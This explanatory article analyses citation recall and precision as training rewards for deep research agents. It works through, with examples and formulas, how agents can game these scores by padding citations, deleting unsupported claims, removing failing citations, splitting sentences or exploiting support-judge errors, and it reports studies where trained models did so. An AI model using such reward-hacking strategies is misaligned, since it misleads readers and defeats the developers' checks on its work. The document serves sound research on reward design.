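# Citation recall and citation precision as training rewards, and the incentive to over-cite

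## How citations in generated text are scored

Citation recall and citation precision measure how well the citations in a machine-written text support its content. Citation recall is the share of claims whose cited sources, taken together, support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their claim. Researchers introduced both in 2023 to evaluate search engines and language models that answer with references. Developers have since begun to use them in training too, as part of the reward (the score a model is trained to raise). A model can raise this score by citing better, but also by over-citation (attaching citations that add little or no support) or omission (leaving out a claim, or its citation, because including it could lower the score).

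The models at issue are mostly deep research agents, which are language models that search in several steps and then write a long report with citations to web pages. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) includes products from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit in this group and finds that such systems increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. Several models often divide the work within a system. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines open-source systems in which a "searcher" compresses web pages into summaries and snippets, a "researcher" turns these into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report.

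Checking citation markers by hand is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about four dollars to have people check a single machine-written biography of 110 to 150 words, fact by fact. Training requires scores for many thousands of much longer texts, so a second model, the support judge, does the checking. It takes a claim and the text of its cited sources and outputs whether that text supports the claim.

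### The definitions for human raters

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined citation recall and citation precision in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, a study in which people rated the answers of four commercial search engines. The study treats each sentence as one claim. Raters first set aside the few sentences that need no citation, which are the system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. They keep every sentence about the outside world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic".

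For each remaining claim, the rater applies a test from an earlier framework called "attributable to identified sources". A claim passes if an ordinary listener would agree that it holds according to the cited web pages, taken together. The pages must support the whole claim. Citation recall is the number of claims that pass divided by the number that needed a citation.

Citation precision is the number of citations that count as supporting their claims, divided by all citations in the answer. Raters mark each citation as giving its claim full, partial or no support. A citation that gives full support counts. One that gives partial support counts only if the claim's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence crediting cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, where one page covers the heart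 and another the cholesterol. Each page gives only partial support, but together they support the whole sentence, so both citations count.

The reason for having two measures was plain from the start. An answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall, as Liu and colleagues observe, and precision exists to mark it down. To get one number they take the harmonic mean, citation F1:

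F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of citation recall and citation precision, so it stays close to the lower of the two. With recall at 1 and precision at 0.2, F1 is 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.6.

### The automatic version

In the same year Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced the human rater with a support judge. Their benchmark, ALCE, poses questions from three datasets and asks a system to answer from a large collection of 100-word passages, citing as it goes. The judge is an entailment classifier called TRUE, a model with 11 billion parameters that takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Write φ(premise, hypothesis) for that output, s for a claim, C for the set of passages it cites and c for one of them.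 ALCE's rules are then:

- The recall of s is 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.
- The precision of c is 1 if the recall of s is 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

Averaging the first score over all claims gives citation recall, and averaging the last over all citations gives citation precision.

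Under the second rule, a citation loses its point only if its passage doesn't support the claim alone and the other citations still fully support the claim without it. A passage that doesn't support the claim alone therefore keeps its point if the others don't fully support the claim without it, as with the two cycling pages. ALCE also gives full marks to a redundant citation, as long as its passage supports the claim alone. Gao and colleagues chose this deliberately, since human writers also cite more than the minimum.

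Precision requires a recall of 1 because the test for irrelevance cannot catch useless citations when the claim is unsupported. Suppose a claim has three citations that do not support it even together. A citation is irrelevant only if the others still support the claim after it is removed. Here the remaining two never do, so without the recall requirement all three useless citations would count as precise.

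ALCE also allows at most three citations per claim, on the ground that more "usually do not help". The cap matters little in a benchmark, but in a training reward it limits how many unnecessary citations a model can add to a claim. A reward that uses ALCE's formulas without the cap does not have that limit.

TRUE has no category for partial support, so if one passage supports half of a claim and two others jointly support all of it, ALCE wrongly marks the first as irrelevant. Liu's raters would have counted it. Gao and colleagues tried prompting ChatGPT to recognise partial support and got poor results. They found that the automatic verdicts matched human labels 85.1 percent of the time for recall and 77.6 percent for precision. People agreed with ALCE on about two thirds of the citations it flagged as irrelevant. That is good enough for ranking systems, where errors partly cancel, but less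 reliable for telling a model which individual citations to drop.

Both measures are still used, with newer judges. Hirsch and colleagues call citation recall the standard metric for citation quality in deep research. Their judge is GPT-5 mini, a general language model given written instructions for determining whether a sentence needs a citation, which citations belong to it, and whether the cited text supports it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for scientific questions in which citation recall and citation precision are two of the four components of the final score. Recall in this benchmark still requires full support, while precision also counts partial support, which is one of several variations on the 2023 definition.

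### Scoring one answer by hand

Take a three-sentence answer to a question about the Suez Canal, with letters standing for cited pages:

*The canal opened in 1869, and Egypt nationalised it in 1956 (A, B). It spares ships between Europe and Asia the voyage around Africa (C, D). About 12 percent of world trade passes through it.*

Page A covers only the opening, and page B covers only the nationalisation. Page C describes the shorter route. Page D is about fish in the canal.

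| Claim | Recall | Precision of its citations |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and nationalisation | 1: A and B together entail it | A: 1, B: 1. Neither suffices alone, but the claim loses its support if either goes |
| Shorter route | 1: C and D together entail it | C: 1. D: 0, since D fails alone and C suffices without it |
| Share of world trade | 0: no citation | Nothing to score |
| Whole answer | 2/3 | 3/4 |

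F1 is 2 × (3/4 × 2/3) / (3/4 + 2/3), which is 12/17, or about 0.71. Liu's rules for human raters give the same figures here. The uncited sentence lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. The score doesn't depend on whether that sentence is true or useful to the person who asked.

### What "recall" divides by

Citation recall divides by the number of claims the agent wrote, regardless of what it should have written. The name can mislead readers who know recall from search, where it is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, so missing one lowers it. Deleting the sentence about world trade from the answer above raises citation recall from 2/3 to 1, and F1 from 0.71 to 0.86. Also deleting the citation to page D makes both citation recall and citation precision perfect, although the answer contains less than before.

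Other researchers call this kind of ratio precision. Min and colleagues define factual precision as the share of facts in a text that are supported, and warn that a model may score higher by writing fewer facts or by declining to answer. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, keep that ratio and add factual recall. They extract facts from documents retrieved for the question, have a model rate their importance, and keep the ones that an answer should include. Factual recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers. Suppose the list for the Suez question held eight facts, including the four in the answer (the two dates, the route and the trade share). Deleting the last sentence would cut factual recall from 4/8 to 3/8 but raise citation recall to 1.

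ALCE's tests show that a system can get near-perfect citation scores while giving incomplete answers. Gao and colleagues built a dummy system that copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that passage. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions with several short answers each, it scored 98.7 on both citation recall and citation precision, while ChatGPT scored 73.6 and 72.5. But its responses contained only 18.9 percent of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4 percent for ChatGPT. The problem is visible in ALCE because the benchmark reports correctness alongside citation quality. A developer who uses the citation scores as a reward without the correctness score loses this check, unless the reward also has a coverage term, which rewards including the information the question calls for.

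### From a measure to a reward

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change a model's behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method called GRPO. The model being trained generates a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper), and a scorer gives each answer a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make the words of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

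When the reward arrives only at the end, every word of an answer receives the same credit, so a useless citation in a good answer is reinforced along with the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences between scores. Four answers that score 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 get adjusted rewards of −1, −1, +1 and +1, and so do four that score 0.60, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.62. If answers are otherwise alike, a citation habit that raises the score by 0.02 can therefore be reinforced as strongly as one that raises it by 0.2.

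Training on a citation score favours any answer that raises it, including answers whose citations the judge wrongly accepts, whereas evaluation applies the score to answers that were not optimised for it. A mild form of this pressure appears in ALCE, where Gao and colleagues sampled four ChatGPT answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On ASQA, automatic recall rose by 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, but recall according to human raters rose by only 4.6, from 74.7 to 79.3. The gap was smaller on ELI5, where automatic recall rose by 10.2 points and human-rated recall by 8.9. The human ratings cover only about a hundred questions per dataset, so these sizes are rough. Still, choosing once among four answers improved recall by less than the automatic scores implied. Reinforcement learning repeats such choices over thousands of steps and changes the model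 each time. This can lead a model to copy retrieved text word for word to maximise citation precision, an example given by Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) in *DR Tulu*, where they trained a deep research agent with a variant of GRPO.

People optimising by hand behave much the same way. In the 2026 CheckThat! contest, programs wrote fact-checking articles from a supplied set of web pages, and a small language model judged whether each cited sentence had support. Another part of the score rewarded citing every supplied page at least once. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the entry that came second of eleven. It fills templates with one copied sentence and one citation for each page, because prose from a language model scored lower. Before using a sentence, the program checks it with the contest's own judge and prompt, and if the judge rejects it, the program tries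 the next sentence from the page. In validation runs, this check alone raised the citation score by 0.031, while the measure of agreement with human-written articles barely changed. The winning entry scored 0.671 on citations, and the second-placed entry scored 0.299. Galat and Rizoiu suspect, but did not test, that the winner left out citations the judge would reject.

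## What each scoring rule pays an agent to do

Suppose a deep research agent has drafted ten sentences, each of which counts as one claim. Six have one citation that supports them, two have one citation that does not, and two have no citation. Citation recall is 6/10 (0.60), citation precision is 6/8 (0.75), and F1 is 0.67.

The agent could revise the draft in any of these ways:

- Padding: attach three more sources to each of the four unsupported sentences. Two of the sentences gain support, each from one decisive source, and the other ten new sources contribute nothing.
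- Uncite: remove the two failing citations and leave the text alone.
- Repair: cite only the two decisive sources and remove the failing citations.
- Deletion: remove the four unsupported sentences.

| Version | Supported sentences | Citations | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 6 of 10 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Padding | 8 of 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Uncite | 6 of 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
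| Repair | 8 of 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Deletion | 6 of 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even when citation recall is the whole reward, deleting unsupported sentences works better than padding with extra citations, because recall is the fraction of the agent's own sentences that its citations support. Adding precision to the reward makes padding less attractive, but deletion still earns a perfect score.

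Repair requires searching and helps the reader most, but it scores lower than deletion. If the agent repairs two sentences and deletes the other two, it scores 1.00 with eight sentences, the same as it would with six. A single well-cited sentence would also score 1.00. Only another part of the reward, such as a coverage term, could give the agent a reason to do the extra work.

This kind of omission has appeared in training. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to avoid factual errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

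An agent can also raise an average by adding safe claims. If it adds ten sentences to the draft, each copying a fact from a page and citing that page, recall rises to 16/20, precision to 16/18 and F1 to 0.84, whether or not those facts are relevant. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports a similar effect. Rewarding only the share of supported facts raised that share by 24.7 percentage points and also raised the number of supported facts. But the trained model's answers won only 43.5 percent of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant. When training also rewarded relevance, the share of supported facts still rose by 23.1 points, and the win rate reached 54.4 percent.

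### How much weight on recall makes padding pay

Padding lowers F1 in the example, but a developer may care more about recall than precision. The simplest way to express that is a linear mix, w × recall + (1 − w) × precision:

- Draft: 0.60w + 0.75(1 − w) = 0.75 − 0.15w
- Padding: 0.80w + 0.40(1 − w) = 0.40 + 0.40w

Padding the draft raises its score when w, the weight on recall, exceeds about 0.64. Padding adds 0.20 to recall and takes 0.35 from precision, so recall has to count more than 1.75 times as much as precision.

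The other common choice is F-beta, a weighted version of F1:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision, and a β below 1 gives it less. The draft and the padded version score the same when β² = 2.8, so the padded version scores higher when β exceeds about 1.67. At β = 2, a common setting, the padded version scores 0.67 and the draft 0.63.

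These break-even points depend on how many sentences the padding rescues. They would fall to w = 0.50 and β = 1.26 if it rescued three instead of two, and rise to w = 0.80 and β = 2.53 if it rescued only one.

The two formulas also differ on Liu and colleagues' extreme case, an answer that cites the whole internet. Its recall is 1 and its precision is near 0, so a linear mix gives it a reward of about w, which is higher than the draft's reward once w exceeds 0.65. F-beta gives it a reward near 0 at any fixed β, because the score approaches zero as precision does.

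In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared such formulas in training, using checklists instead of citations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. Recall was the weighted share of checklist items an answer covered, and precision was the share of its sentences that were necessary and factually correct. The checklist is fixed in advance, so deleting sentences cannot raise recall. All figures below are percentages.

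| Reward used in training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 26.3 |
| Recall only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| Plain average | 26.2 | 55.3 | 32.8 |
| F1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 37.5 |
| F-beta, β = 1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 | 38.6 |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 36.7 |

Training on recall alone made answers almost four times as long, and a judge preferred them to the original model's in only 3.1 percent of cases. Under the plain average, the model offset low recall with high precision, which is harder to do under a harmonic mean. Raising β from 1.25 to 2 lowered precision by 5.4 points without improving recall. The best β for a citation reward could well be different, but the direction of the effect fits the calculation that giving recall more weight weakens the penalty for unnecessary material.

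### When one more citation pays

F1 also has a break-even point for a single citation. Let N be the number of sentences, C the number of citations and S the number of supported sentences. If each supported sentence has exactly one useful citation, recall is S/N, precision is S/C, and

F1 = 2S / (N + C)

The draft's F1 is 12/18. Adding one citation to an unsupported sentence raises C by 1 and raises S by 1 with probability p, the chance that the new source supports the sentence. Expected F1 rises if p is greater than S/(N + C), which is half the current F1, or 1/3 for the draft. Only two of the twelve padding sources supported their sentences, a rate of 1/6, which is half that threshold.

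Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a general result of this kind for programs that assign labels. To maximise F1, a program with accurate probabilities should assign a label whenever its chance of being right is at least half the best F1 the program can reach. This threshold is never above 50 percent, and it is lowest for the programs with the lowest achievable F1. By the formula above, an agent with an F1 of 0.20 gains from adding any citation that has more than a 10 percent chance of turning an unsupported sentence into a supported one.

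The threshold is higher for a new sentence. A sentence with one citation adds 1 to both N and C, so it raises the expected score only if its chance of support exceeds the current F1. That threshold is 2/3 for the draft and rises with F1, so a weak agent gains from speculative citations that a strong agent would do better to leave out.

Lipton and colleagues also showed that a program that can't tell which labels are right should assign all of them. Something similar holds for citations, because ALCE's rules give full credit to redundant ones. Suppose each source has a 30 percent chance of supporting its sentence alone, and the agent can't tell which sources do. Precision then stays at 0.30 on average however many sources the agent cites, because it falls only when the added citations are worse than the existing ones. Recall is 0.30 with one source per sentence, 0.66 with three and 0.97 with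 ten, so F1 rises from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.46.

An agent can even raise its precision by adding redundant citations while leaving the bad ones in place. If it adds three more fully supporting sources to each of the draft's six supported sentences, precision rises from 6/8 to 24/26 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.73, though the number of supported sentences stays the same. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model trained to write critiques that match human ones. The model wrote too many critiques when it was rewarded for recall. When the reward was based on F1, it eventually repeated identical critiques, until the researchers told the judge to check for repetition.

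### Summed and averaged rewards

Recall and precision are averages, but a reward can also be a sum that adds an amount w for every supported sentence and useful citation, and subtracts w for every unsupported sentence and citation that isn't useful. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used such a sum in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*.

In the draft, six sentences pass and four fail, which gives 2w. Six citations pass and two fail, which gives 4w, for a total of 6w. Padding lowers the total to 2w, deletion raises it to 12w, and repair raises it to 14w. If the agent repairs two of the failing sentences and deletes the other two, the total is 16w. Unlike an average, a sum therefore rewards eight supported sentences more than six.

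The drawback is that the reward keeps growing with every item that passes. Ten safe sentences copied from sources, with a citation each, add 20w. The eighteen redundant citations from the previous example add 18w and quadruple the draft's reward. Under F1, adding redundant citations could never raise the draft's score above 0.75, because recall would stay at 0.60. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the answer with more passing items still has the advantage.

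Even the term called precision rewards adding citations. A citation with probability p of passing adds pw − (1 − p)w to the reward on average, which is positive whenever p is above 50 percent, however good the other citations are. An agent whose citations pass 90 percent of the time still gains by adding ones that pass 60 percent of the time, although its citation precision falls.

The break-even probability is lower still when the agent adds a citation to an unsupported sentence. If the new source supports the sentence, the agent gains w for the citation and another 2w because the sentence moves from −w to +w. If not, the agent loses w. It therefore breaks even at a 25 percent chance of support, compared with 33 percent under F1 for the same draft.

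A developer can raise the confidence threshold by penalizing failures more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes such a rule for answering questions, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A penalty of 1 corresponds to t = 0.5, a penalty of 3 to t = 0.75, and a penalty of 9 to t = 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule in which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a mistake loses t, and notes that the incentive does not ensure that a model knows its own chance of being right. Similarly, a 75 percent threshold for citations helps only if the agent can tell a citation that is 60 percent likely to be correct from one that is 90 percent likely.

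If a rule rewards citations with no penalty and no check for support, an agent gains by adding any citation, even one that supports nothing. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) deliberately used such a reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The model was rewarded for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. Citations rose about elevenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer. Accuracy fell from 50 percent to 7 percent, mostly because answers grew to fill the 256-token limit and left no room for the final yes or no. In one set of the trained model's answers, every case name passed a format check, but that check didn't test whether the cases exist.

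### Three tests of whether a citation helps

So far we have counted a citation as useful if it passes ALCE's test. A source fails that test if it neither supports the statement on its own nor is needed for the other cited sources to support it. Other researchers have made the test stricter or looser.

*Think&Cite* (Li and Ng, 2024) uses a strict leave-one-out test. A citation passes only if the cited sources together support the claim and the remaining sources do not support it without that citation. If two cited sources each support the whole claim, both fail, because the claim is still supported when either is removed. The paper uses the resulting F1 as part of a reward that guides a search over possible next sentences, without training the model.

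Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) loosened ALCE's precision test in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*. They noticed that ALCE can reject two citations that supply the same needed fact. Suppose a claim has two parts, pages A and B both support the first part, and page C supports the second. Neither A nor B supports the whole claim alone, and removing either one leaves the claim supported, so ALCE marks both as irrelevant, although the claim needs one of them. In their version, a citation passes if it supports the claim alone, or if some subset of the other citations supports the claim only when it is added.

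The tests agree on simple cases and diverge once sources overlap. The table shows how many citations pass.

| Sources cited for one claim | ALCE | Strict leave-one-out | Subset test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that cover one half each | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| One that covers everything, one irrelevant | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Two that each cover everything | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Two that cover the first half, one that covers the second | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
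| One that covers everything, two that cover one half each | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Used as a reward, the strict test would train the agent to cite as little as possible, because one redundant source on one supported sentence cuts the draft's precision from 6/8 to 5/9 and its F1 from 0.67 to 0.58. This would apply even to medical advice, where Gao and colleagues thought readers might welcome several sources. The subset test would not penalize the agent for adding any source that repeats part of the evidence. Qian and colleagues concluded that the better choice depends on the use, and reported both their own scores and ALCE's.

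The choice of test can change how models rank. On questions from ELI5, a dataset of everyday "how" and "why" questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a precision of 24.9 percent under ALCE's test, the lowest of seven models given two worked examples. Under the subset test, its precision was 47.2 percent, the third highest. The scores probably differ because it often cited overlapping passages.

The paper's text requires that the subset cannot support the claim by itself, but the printed formula omits this condition. Taken literally, the formula accepts an irrelevant source whenever the other sources support the claim, because they still support it when the irrelevant one is added. All the sources on the two rescued sentences would then count, and padding would raise F1 to between 0.69 and 0.75, above the draft's score.

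Under the loosest test, a source only has to be on topic. If every source in the example is on topic, precision is 1 with or without padding. F1 is then 0.75 for the draft and 0.89 for both the padded version and an honest repair. The reward for DR Tulu is close to this test, since Shao and colleagues ask whether a claim's cited snippets, taken together, are relevant to it.

Averaging in a different order also reduces the penalty for padding. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for answers that cite both text and images, averages precision within each sentence and then across sentences, so twelve bad citations on four sentences can lower only those four sentences' scores. If sentences without citations are left out of the average, padding lowers precision from 0.75 to about 0.66 instead of 0.40, and F1 rises from 0.67 to about 0.72. The benchmark also gives half credit for partial support, which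 would reduce the penalty further.

Some methods don't use a removal test. *CiteEval* (2025) treats redundancy as a separate fault and rates a sentence's citations from 1 to 5. A sentence can still get a 4 with one slightly unnecessary citation or one possibly missing citation, so the scale penalizes mild padding and mild omission equally. Another method compares citations with a fixed list of correct sources. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) shows that such lists miss valid duplicates, for example when a document gives a figure in a chart and again in a sentence. Rewarding an agent for matching such a list would train it to guess which copy the list includes.

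### Errors by the support judge

The calculations above assume a judge that makes no mistakes. In ALCE's human evaluation, the judge accepted 17.7 percent of the sentences whose citations people found insufficient. One in six of the padding sources, or 17 percent, was truly decisive. If a useless source also has a 17.7 percent chance of passing, the share of padding sources that pass rises to about 31 percent. That exceeds the summed reward's break-even of 25 percent and falls just short of F1's 33 percent. The figure is only an illustration, since a judge is likely to repeat its mistakes on similar pages, and an agent can learn during training which pages those are.

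Shared vocabulary is one likely cause of wrong acceptances. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found that systems sometimes cite a source because it has the same keywords as a sentence, not because it supports it. In one case, a system cited a page on the International Organization for Standardization's document style for a statement about plain English. A judge that makes the same mistake will accept sources that only share a sentence's topic, and so will reward an agent well for padding its answer with them.

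Wrong rejections can also encourage an agent to add redundant citations, because if the judge rejects one good source, it may still accept another for the same claim. But wrong "irrelevant" verdicts lead the agent to drop sources that help.

The judge's errors also matter when it is less reliable on one measure than the other. ALCE's judge agrees with people 85.1 percent of the time on recall and 77.6 percent on precision. At those rates, random errors equally likely in either direction shrink the measured differences between two versions to 70 percent of their true size for recall and 55 percent for precision. Padding then appears to raise recall by 0.14 and lower precision by 0.19. In a linear mix, this lowers the break-even weight on recall, w, from 0.64 to 0.58, so a developer who chose w = 0.60 to discourage padding would encourage it.

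Newer judges show a similar imbalance. Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models on 40 answers. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 for whether an answer covered a checklist item, and from 0.35 to 0.58 for whether a sentence was necessary. Coverage seems to be easier to judge than necessity, and a reward against over-citation depends on judging necessity.

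### What counts as a claim

ALCE includes every sentence in the denominator of citation recall. Qian and colleagues considered this too strict for common knowledge and for transitions such as "Next, I will answer the question", so they skip a sentence if it has no citation and the retrieved passages, taken together, do not support it.

If recall were used as a training reward, an agent could exploit this exemption. Suppose no retrieved passage supports any of the draft's four unsupported sentences. The exemption excludes the two without citations from recall, which rises to 6/8. If the agent then removes the two failing citations, those sentences are excluded too, and recall, precision and F1 all reach 1.00. Deleting all four sentences would earn the same score, but removing only the citations leaves the unsupported claims in the report with nothing to mark them as doubtful.

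When the sentence is the unit of scoring, an agent can also raise its score by splitting or merging sentences, without adding a fact or a source. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that one sentence can hold several claims and left a finer division to later work. If each of the six supported sentences contains two facts, the agent can split them into twelve and repeat the citation on each half. Recall becomes 12/16, precision 12/14 and F1 0.80. If the agent instead merges the four unsupported sentences into one, F1 is also 0.80.

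Scoring smaller units removes much of this advantage. *ALiiCE* (2024) applies ALCE's tests to each claim within a sentence, along with the citations attached to that claim. An unsupported claim then fails without causing the rest of its sentence to fail, and the agent gains nothing by packing several unsupported claims into one sentence. But the text still has to be divided into claims, and if a model does this, the agent can learn to exploit that model's mistakes during training.

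Scoring precision over larger units of text leaves more room for padding. A line can hold several sentences, so an unnecessary one may not lower the score if the rest of the line is useful. Ryu and colleagues trained one model with precision scored per sentence and another with precision scored per line. The per-line model's answers were a third longer and covered slightly more of the checklist (35.7 percent against 33.8), but they won fewer comparisons with the original model's answers (37.8 percent against 44.0).

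## Experiments that changed the citation reward

A scoring rule can favour padding or deletion without any model learning to do either. To test whether models learn to, researchers change one part of the reward, keep the rest of the set-up the same and compare the answers. Some experiments only use the score to choose among answers a model has already written, which shows which kinds of answer score highest. Others also train the model, which shows whether it learns to pad or delete, and how much.

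### A reward from removing the cited text

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct tests of over-citation. An 8-billion-parameter model answers questions about long documents. The sentences in each document are numbered, and after each claim the model gives the numbers of the sentences that support it.

Their reward uses no support judge. It measures how much the model's own probability of writing the claim depends on the cited sentences, and it has two parts:

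- Necessity: log p(claim | whole document) − log p(claim | document without the cited sentences)
- Sufficiency: log p(claim | cited sentences alone) − log p(claim | whole document)

When the two are added, the whole-document terms cancel:

reward = log p(claim | cited sentences alone) − log p(claim | document without the cited sentences)

The reward is high when the cited sentences are enough to produce the claim and the rest of the document is not.

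This formula treats redundancy differently from the tests in the previous section. Suppose sentences 12 and 40 state the same fact. If the model cites only sentence 12, removing it leaves sentence 40 in place, so the claim stays about as probable and the reward is near zero. Citing both raises the reward sharply, which gives the model an incentive to cite every copy of the evidence. A strict leave-one-out test would reject both citations.

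An irrelevant third sentence would barely lower the reward, since it changes neither probability much unless it distracts the model. Even citing the whole document would score well, because removing it would leave nothing to support the claim. The formula therefore needs a separate limit on length, and Chuang and colleagues discard any citation of more than 384 tokens (words or pieces of words) unless it is a single sentence.

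### Choosing the longest citations

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten candidate citations for each claim, about five of them distinct on average. Chuang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing among them. They kept the wording of the answers fixed, so no rule could score higher by deleting a claim. GPT-4o scored the results.

The table gives recall, precision and F1 as percentages on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that draw on several documents. Citation length is the average over all five datasets in the benchmark.

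| How the citation was chosen | Recall | Precision | F1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Longest candidate | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Highest reward, 384-token limit | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| Highest reward, 256-token limit | 65.8 | 78.8 | 66.4 | 84.5 |
| Highest reward, no limit | 67.9 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 121.9 |

Choosing the longest candidate is pure padding, because the rule selects citations without regard to their content. It raised recall by 5.7 points and lowered precision by 4.3. F1 still rose by one point, so a developer who used F1 to compare the two versions would have preferred the padded one. If the reward is a weighted average of recall and precision, the longest citations score higher once the weight on recall exceeds 0.43. The break-even weight in the worked example was 0.64, so padding needed less weight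 on recall to raise the reward here.

But the other rows show that higher recall does not require padding. With the 256-token limit, the selected citations were almost exactly as long as the original ones, and both recall and precision improved. Without a limit, citations grew by almost half, and recall was slightly higher than under the 384-token limit, but precision was 1.7 points lower.

### How training magnified a difference in length

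Chuang and colleagues next trained the model with SimPO, a method that takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Both answers in a pair had the same wording, but the preferred one had the model's highest-reward citations and the rejected one had its original citations.

The preferred citations were slightly longer. On the benchmark, choosing citations by reward lengthened them by 12 percent, from 83.5 to 93.4 tokens, and the length gap in the training pairs was presumably similar. Training on such pairs can teach a model to cite the right sentences or to cite more sentences.

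To block the second lesson, Chuang and colleagues made both answers cite the same number of sentences. If the rejected answer cited fewer, they added citations chosen at random from within five to ten sentences of the existing ones. If it cited more, they removed some at random.

| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 examples, not balanced | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
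| 1,000 examples, balanced | 62.5 | 78.9 | 65.7 | 90.1 |
| 2,000 examples, balanced | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| 4,000 examples, balanced | 68.5 | 80.4 | 70.3 | 134.1 |
| 8,000 examples, balanced | 63.6 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

Without balancing, a small difference in the training pairs led to an 83 percent increase in length. Precision fell by 15 points, and recall rose by less than half as much as it did with balancing. This is the clearest case of learned over-citation among these experiments.

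The unbalanced model over-cited because length happened to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, so this is not quite a case of a model exploiting a citation score. Its F1 was lower than the untrained model's, and a linear mix of recall and precision would favour it only if recall had a weight above 0.8. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of length. Balancing removes the length cue, but it also adds random citations to the rejected answers, and the model may have learned from these examples of bad padding too.

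Length kept growing even with balancing. At 8,000 examples, citations averaged 195.2 tokens, more than twice the original length, and almost all of the gain in F1 had disappeared. Recall also fell, so the extra text did not improve support. Chuang and colleagues attribute the decline to training on answers the model had written before training began. SimPO has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point, so over a long run its answers can drift away from those in the data. In a separate experiment, they generated 2,000 new pairs after each round of training, and scores kept improving for three rounds. This fits their explanation and suggests that part of the problem comes from the training method rather than the reward.

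The model did not achieve these results by omitting claims. Both answers in each pair made the same claims, so training on them did not teach it to leave any out. Its average correctness score was 69.6 before training and 69.8 after training on 2,000 examples.

### Selecting for recall without padding

If citation recall alone encouraged padding, choosing answers by recall should lower precision. The best-of-four selection by Gao and colleagues had the opposite effect.

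| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Expected answers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 73.6 → 84.8 | 72.5 → 81.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| ELI5 | 51.1 → 69.3 | 50.0 → 67.8 | 12.0 → 11.4 |
| QAMPARI | 20.5 → 21.2 | 20.9 → 21.4 | 20.8 → 22.8 |

The selection made little difference on QAMPARI, which asks for lists, such as the films in which an actor appeared. On the other two datasets, precision rose almost as much as recall. Human raters also found that precision rose, from 76.6 to 81.9 on ASQA and from 52.4 to 60.6 on ELI5. Coverage of the expected answers barely changed, so there is little sign of omission either.

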